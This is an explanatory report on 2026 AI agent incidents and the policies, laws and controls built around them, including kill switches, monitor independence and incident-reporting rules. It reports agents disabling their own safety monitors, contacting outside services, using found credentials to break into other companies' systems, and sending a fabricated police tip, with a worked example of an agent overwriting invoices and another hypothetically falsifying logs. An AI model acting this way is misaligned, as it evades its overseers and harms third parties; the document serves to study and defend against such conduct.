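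A monitor has to be independent of the agent it watches. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two agents had disabled or weakened monitoring during internal coding jobs and that it had no satisfying explanation yet (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). METR and Redwood had recommended that OpenAI separate its monitor more firmly from its agents, confirm that monitoring is running, and review agents at regular intervals during a task, not only at the end. Confirming that the monitor is running is probably the easiest for other companies to copy, because the monitor can send a signal every minute and a missed signal can trigger an alert.

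### Stopping the model's output

In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training used DNS to contact an outside chatbot, and the company was slow to stop the run even though a monitor had detected the problem. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, staff were unsure whether to stop it, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later.

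On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping jobs across its research computers. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job gets its own identifier. Whenever a job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After an order to stop, Control Room refuses further requests, and the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. The delay arises because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

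OpenAI put the switch at this point because researchers constantly write and change their experiments' code, while all the experiments get model output through a few shared programs. The switch therefore works even if an experiment's own code is broken. If Control Room itself fails, all requests fail too, which is sensible for experiments with dangerous models, though an outage would also halt plenty of harmless work.

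Control Room doesn't detect problems or undo what an agent has done, and it may not end everything the agent started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process can keep running after it loses access to the model. For example, if an agent has already launched a program that deletes customer records one by one, the program can finish without the model, so the operator has to end it and cancel its credentials separately. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room and no figures on how often the company has used it.

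The 35 seconds also start only when a person or an automatic monitor gives the order. The table shows how many actions a single agent working at 200 actions an hour could take between its first bad action and the end of its output.

| Time to detect | Time to decide | Time to stop | Total | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 seconds | 60 minutes 35 seconds | 202 |
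| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 0 | 60 minutes | 200 |
| 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 seconds | 35 minutes 35 seconds | 119 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 35 seconds | 10 minutes 35 seconds | 35 |
| 5 seconds | 0 (automatic) | 35 seconds | 40 seconds | 2 |

If detection and decision take an hour, an instant switch would prevent only two of the 202 actions, while detecting the problem 25 minutes sooner would prevent 83. The 35-second stopping time matters only in the last row, where software both detects the problem and gives the order. In the September case, an immediate order and a 35-second stop would have ended the run about 19 minutes after the trouble began. Most of that improvement would have come from avoiding the confusion over whether to stop.

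Faster decisions will sometimes be wrong, and stopping has downsides too. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend much more of their systems than they need to. Giving each job a separate identifier helps, because the operator can stop one job and leave the others running.

### One incident, from readiness to public report

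Suppose the invoicing company gave its coding agent broad access after all. At 14:00 the agent looks for realistic data for the discount test. It finds an old settings file with two keys, one for the live customer database and one for a supplier's ordering system. It downloads orders from the supplier and overwrites the invoices of 400 customers with them. The monitor raises an alert at 14:20, and the programmer stops the agent at 14:30. Nobody told the agent to do any of this, so it is a control incident.

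The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists ten practices for such events. The first covers technical limits, which this company neglected. The National Law Review summarises each of the others. Most of them make sense even for a company that uses an agent but doesn't train one.

For readiness, the subject of Practice 2, the agencies recommend clear criteria for what counts as an incident, a severity score, drills, and a way for outsiders to report problems. They also want independent auditors, and a risk assessment that senior leaders accept before work starts. The invoicing company could have decided months earlier that any unplanned change to live customer records is severe, and that the programmer on duty may stop the agent without asking anyone. A drill would have shown whether she knew how to stop it. If the company had published a contact address, the supplier might have reported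 the odd downloads at 14:05, before the company's own monitor noticed anything.

For detection, practice 3 calls for operators to define the boundaries of each agent's work and to watch the model, the harness, the machine and the network. It also suggests canaries, decoys that give a warning when an agent goes where it shouldn't, such as a false database key that no real job uses. If the settings file had contained one and the agent had tried it first, the company could have known within seconds instead of 20 minutes. Canaries take very little effort to set up, and the table above shows how much difference those minutes make.

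Practice 4 protects the monitor. The agent must have no way to change its logs or interfere with monitoring, so the company would send its logs to a separate account. Operators should also attack their own monitors in tests, and treat everything the monitors read as possibly hostile. In one such test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks on the classifier in Claude Code. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% in a second round, which included some attacks Anthropic had never seen.

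Practice 5 covers preserving evidence after the agent has stopped. The company should keep time-stamped logs that nobody can alter, a copy of the agent's environment, and a record of commands that its controls rejected. Running the agent again may not reveal what happened, because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, as ExecutiveGov notes in its account of the NIST workshop. Developers should also preserve the weights where an investigation needs them. The invoicing company doesn't have the weights, so it would have to ask its AI provider to keep the relevant records. The agencies want people to verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family. The programmer therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's explanation of where the invoices went.

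Practice 6 is to shut down the affected run automatically, pause similar agents, and cancel any credentials the agent used. The operator then rebuilds the environment and looks for anything left behind that could restart the activity or reopen access. According to The Vanguard USA, operators should also have a policy for shutting agents down when monitoring fails or someone tampers with it. Here the programmer pauses the company's other coding agents and replaces the database key. She needs to copy the evidence before rebuilding anything. She can delete her copy of the supplier's key, but only the supplier can cancel the key.

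Recovery (practice 7) takes longer. The company restores the 400 invoices from Monday night's backup, and staff re-enter Tuesday morning's changes by hand. Before restarting the agent, the company rebuilds it from versions known to be clean and checks that the monitor, the logs, the network limits and the off-switch all work. It then replays the recorded incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. Somebody also has to record and accept the remaining risk. If the incident happened in training, a badly designed recovery could also reinforce the behaviour or make it harder for the developer to detect next time. OpenAI's restart after the September incident was fairly cautious. It resumed training on 1 October with its models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

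The last three practices are about telling other people, and the agencies mean them to apply throughout an incident. Under practice 8, the company contacts the supplier on Tuesday afternoon and shares a timeline and the relevant transcripts. The practice would apply even if the agent had used the supplier's system only to reach another target. Practice 9 covers reports to government, starting with those the law requires. The agencies also invite voluntary reports of incidents and near-misses to NIST and NSA. These reports should explain what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it compromised. Practice 10 is to tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. OpenAI has started to do this in a regular form. Its *Safety Systems* page lists a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, published with six initial reports.

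A small company won't do all of this. For the invoicing company, a tested backup and a person with clear authority to stop the agent would probably help more than most of the other items combined.

### The people on the other end

The practices have much less to offer the supplier, which wasn't running an agent. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar considers this the document's main failing. By his count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions in training or testing between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. By his own tally, the true total is probably over 80.

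He also objects that practice 3 leaves out identity logs, which record what access each account and token received and how they used it. These would be the supplier's best evidence. Its own systems would show that the invoicing company's key downloaded an unusual number of orders at 14:05, and the agent couldn't have altered that record. The invoicing company or its AI provider would hold the transcript of the agent's work, and the supplier would have to ask for it.

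Such records help only if they still exist when the victim learns of the incident. TechRadar's contributor gives three examples of delay. An Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and it went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there. Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Many organisations delete such logs after 90 days. Under that policy, Australia would have had six days left to save the earliest records, and the three companies would have lost theirs about a month before Google confirmed the break-ins.

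His company sells security services, and he is a little too harsh on the agencies, which do tell developers to notify everyone affected. But a developer can't notify anyone about an incident it hasn't found, so faster detection would help victims more than a stricter notification rule. Victims can also prepare for late notice. A readiness checklist from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, includes checking whether a company's response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, with details of whom to call, what to request and what the company would owe its own customers. Identity logs kept for a year instead of 90 days would have gone back far enough in all three of TechRadar's cases.

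## How company policies and laws treat the two concerns

When an agent breaks into someone else's systems, its operator's own policy and a few laws determine whether the operator must tell anyone. The same policies and laws set out what a frontier developer must do beforehand to guard its weights and restrain its agents, and most treat these as separate tasks. The rules for weights are usually more specific, while many of the rules for agents' conduct apply only when the model is extremely capable or the harm is very large.

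### What the companies promise about weights

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that names dangerous capabilities and the protection a model needs once it has them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes the two concerns most clearly, with "security mitigations" that protect weights from theft and tampering and "deployment mitigations", such as monitoring, that address what a model does in use.

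Google DeepMind ties its security mitigations to RAND's security levels. It recommends a level slightly above SL2 for models that could cause severe additional harm through hacking, weapons or manipulation. It recommends SL3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 once a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. The recommended protection is therefore weaker for a model with dangerous hacking skills than for one that speeds up research. The company reasons that automated defences could adapt to a stolen hacking model, whereas a stolen research model could help a thief build something much more powerful. These levels are recommendations, and the company may accept weaker security if similar models elsewhere are no better protected.

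OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, promises encryption, detailed logs and approval by several people for access to unreleased weights, but it doesn't commit to a RAND level. Anthropic (2026) lists similar controls that the company planned in 2024, including temporary access and fake weights as bait for intruders. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its then-current standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

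Some of these measures also restrain agents. OpenAI lists sandboxes and restricted network connections among its measures against insider threats, alongside staff screening. Google DeepMind notes that weight security helps prevent a model from copying itself out, though it acknowledges that RAND's framework wasn't designed for that case.

### Thresholds based on ability

The companies' rules on conduct are mostly based on a model's capabilities. OpenAI's framework has three tiers for loss of control, which it defines as people's inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. At the second tier, a model can do sustained expert work and reliably evade detection. At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

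Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the overall rate of AI progress. In February 2026, under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the corresponding threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming hard and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

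Google DeepMind has a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. This threshold is closest to the behaviour seen in 2026 because it concerns a model's ability to get around basic oversight.

Capability thresholds are a sensible way to prepare for catastrophes, but they miss a lot of ordinary damage because they don't measure how much authority an agent has. Google DeepMind treats a model below all its thresholds as an acceptable risk, but such a model could still empty the invoicing company's database if somebody gave it the key. The companies may have other rules for such cases.

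### Models used only inside the company

OpenAI was still testing its research model when the model's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it matters whether the frameworks apply before a release. Google DeepMind requires its mitigations against misuse, including misuse for hacking, only for external deployment. Its mitigations for AI research and misalignment also cover "high-risk internal deployment", but not further development. They would cover a test like OpenAI's only if Google DeepMind counted it as high-risk internal deployment rather than development.

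OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models deployed externally and, "in some cases", models used internally that might circumvent oversight. OpenAI's older, voluntary *Preparedness Framework* is stricter at its highest threshold, Critical. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before deployment, but one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, so a rule tied to deployment would have done little to restrain it.

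OpenAI has since added controls that apply before a model's release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and would introduce safeguards earlier in development. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation, though OpenAI admits it can't yet match that rigour. According to Raj, by November OpenAI required every research job that runs an agent to be linked to an approved safety case.

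OpenAI's controls change once employees start using a model. The company keeps frontier training environments off the live internet, but staff can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure. OpenAI relies more on alignment and live monitoring for these deployed models. An employee's agent may therefore have much more authority than a model in training, although neither has reached a customer.

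Anthropic's current approach relies on disclosure. Version 3.0 of its policy, in force since February 2026, introduced Risk Reports that quantify the risk across "all our deployed models". That phrase alone doesn't make clear how the policy treats a research model that only staff can use.

### California's list of incidents

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most extensive duties.

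California's SB 53 covers both concerns and applies to companies' internal use of models. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer secures unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months. Clymer and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the US and UK institutes assessed models only before external deployment and had no way to track those used internally. SB 53 partly fills that gap, although the state receives the developer's own summary and doesn't test the model.

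The duty to report incidents is much narrower. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

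The legislature recognised the distinction by listing weight theft and loss of control as separate items, but both require a report only if someone is hurt. If a spy copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the first item would not require a report. Nor would the third if an agent broke into a hospital's computers without injuring anyone. Catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

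The injury condition keeps trivial events from being reported to the state, but the state may then learn of a theft only after somebody has used the stolen model, and defenders would benefit most from a report before that happens.

A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Violations can cost a large developer up to $1 million each, and only the state's attorney general can seek that penalty.

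### Europe and New York

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act places its strictest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk. These providers must manage the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

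A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. It treats loss of control and offensive hacking as risks to assess, and the security of weights as a separate commitment. Its reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to make an initial report of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property. The five-day category includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of weights, whether by a person or by the model itself. Unlike SB 53, this category doesn't require an injury.

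The main gap in the EU AI Act's coverage is that it generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A model that a developer uses only for experiments in California may therefore fall outside the Act, even if it attacks a server in Paris.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline helps only when an event meets the law's definition of an incident. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

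### The White House accord and a lawsuit

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The October incident practices are also voluntary. The White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, although no process for doing so existed yet.

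ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord in November when it gave four outside organisations access to its laboratories. Two of the planned reviews concern models' conduct rather than the theft of their weights. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

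Critics consider the access too limited. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She says only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

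On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit alleges public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both claims rely on older law, and neither depends on a definition of a frontier model. Bonta calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

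Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. The suit also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If the suit succeeds, general law may restrain agents more than the statute written for frontier AI. According to the National Law Review, the voluntary October practices will probably become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, which would give them some legal weight in cases like this one.

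### One break-in under several rules

Suppose a large Californian developer is testing an internal agent on a coding task. The agent needs realistic invoices, so it finds an exposed password and uses it to enter an invoicing company's server. It reads the records of 400 customers and leaves. No model weights are transferred and nobody is injured. The developer discovers the break-in on Monday 7 December 2026.

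| Rule | Does the developer have to report? | What could change the answer | Deadline if it must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | An injury, or deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 22 December, to California's Office of Emergency Services |
| EU Act and code | Probably not, if the model is purely for research | The model is already on the EU market and the breach counts as serious | 12 December, to the EU's AI Office |
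| RAISE Act | No, because it isn't in force | The same event after 1 January, if it met the law's definition of an incident | 72 hours, to New York State |
| October federal practices | No, but they recommend it | Nothing, because they are voluntary | None |

Under SB 53, the agent's conduct towards its own developer matters more than the break-in does. If the agent had falsified its logs to hide the intrusion, the developer would have to consider whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A single false log entry about 400 invoices might not show that. The developer would make that judgment first, and it has an obvious interest in the outcome.

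The company frameworks don't clearly fill the gap. OpenAI's would require staff to investigate and to check whether the law requires a report or whether contacting outside parties is otherwise advisable. Google DeepMind says it aims to inform governments when a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The theft of 400 records would be very unlikely to meet that standard.

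The invoicing company could have a clearer duty to disclose the break-in than the developer. Ordinary data breach laws may require it to notify its customers even if it doesn't know whose agent broke in, and those laws generally don't depend on whether the intruder was a person or a program. The rules written for frontier AI probably would not require the developer to disclose it, though other laws or contracts could.

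### Whether these duties should be legal

The best argument for self-regulation is that companies can act quickly. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. Within four months of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had disconnected its training environments from the live internet, built a central off-switch and required safety cases for agents in research. A legislature could hardly have specified those measures in time, and might have specified the wrong ones. OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models also show that a voluntary policy can require more than the law does.

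But a company can loosen its policy as quickly as it can tighten it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, welcomes the attention to misalignment during internal use but finds too little about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the framework in its title, similarly objects that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

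The companies acknowledge that acting alone has limits. Google DeepMind says some of its mitigations will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. On 1 December OpenAI proposed shared rules that would require developers to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. Both points favour common rules, which would have to bind competitors to solve the problem OpenAI describes.

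Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a first step that uses structured transparency to build evidence for later regulation. That justifies starting with reporting, but the injury condition excludes most of the evidence from 2026. A better law would require a report whenever an agent enters an outside party's systems without permission, or a frontier model's weights leave the developer's control without authorisation, whether or not anyone is hurt. Companies could still choose their own sandboxes and monitors.

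A duty to report incidents wouldn't overwhelm the authorities. The Mitiga co-founder's estimate of more than 80 unauthorised agent actions between July and October comes to about five a week, and only some of them reached outsiders. Undetected incidents are the harder problem, because the prospect of a lawsuit gives developers a reason not to look. Anthropic found its first three because it chose to search its old test runs. A reporting law would therefore also need to require developers to keep records of their test runs and search them.
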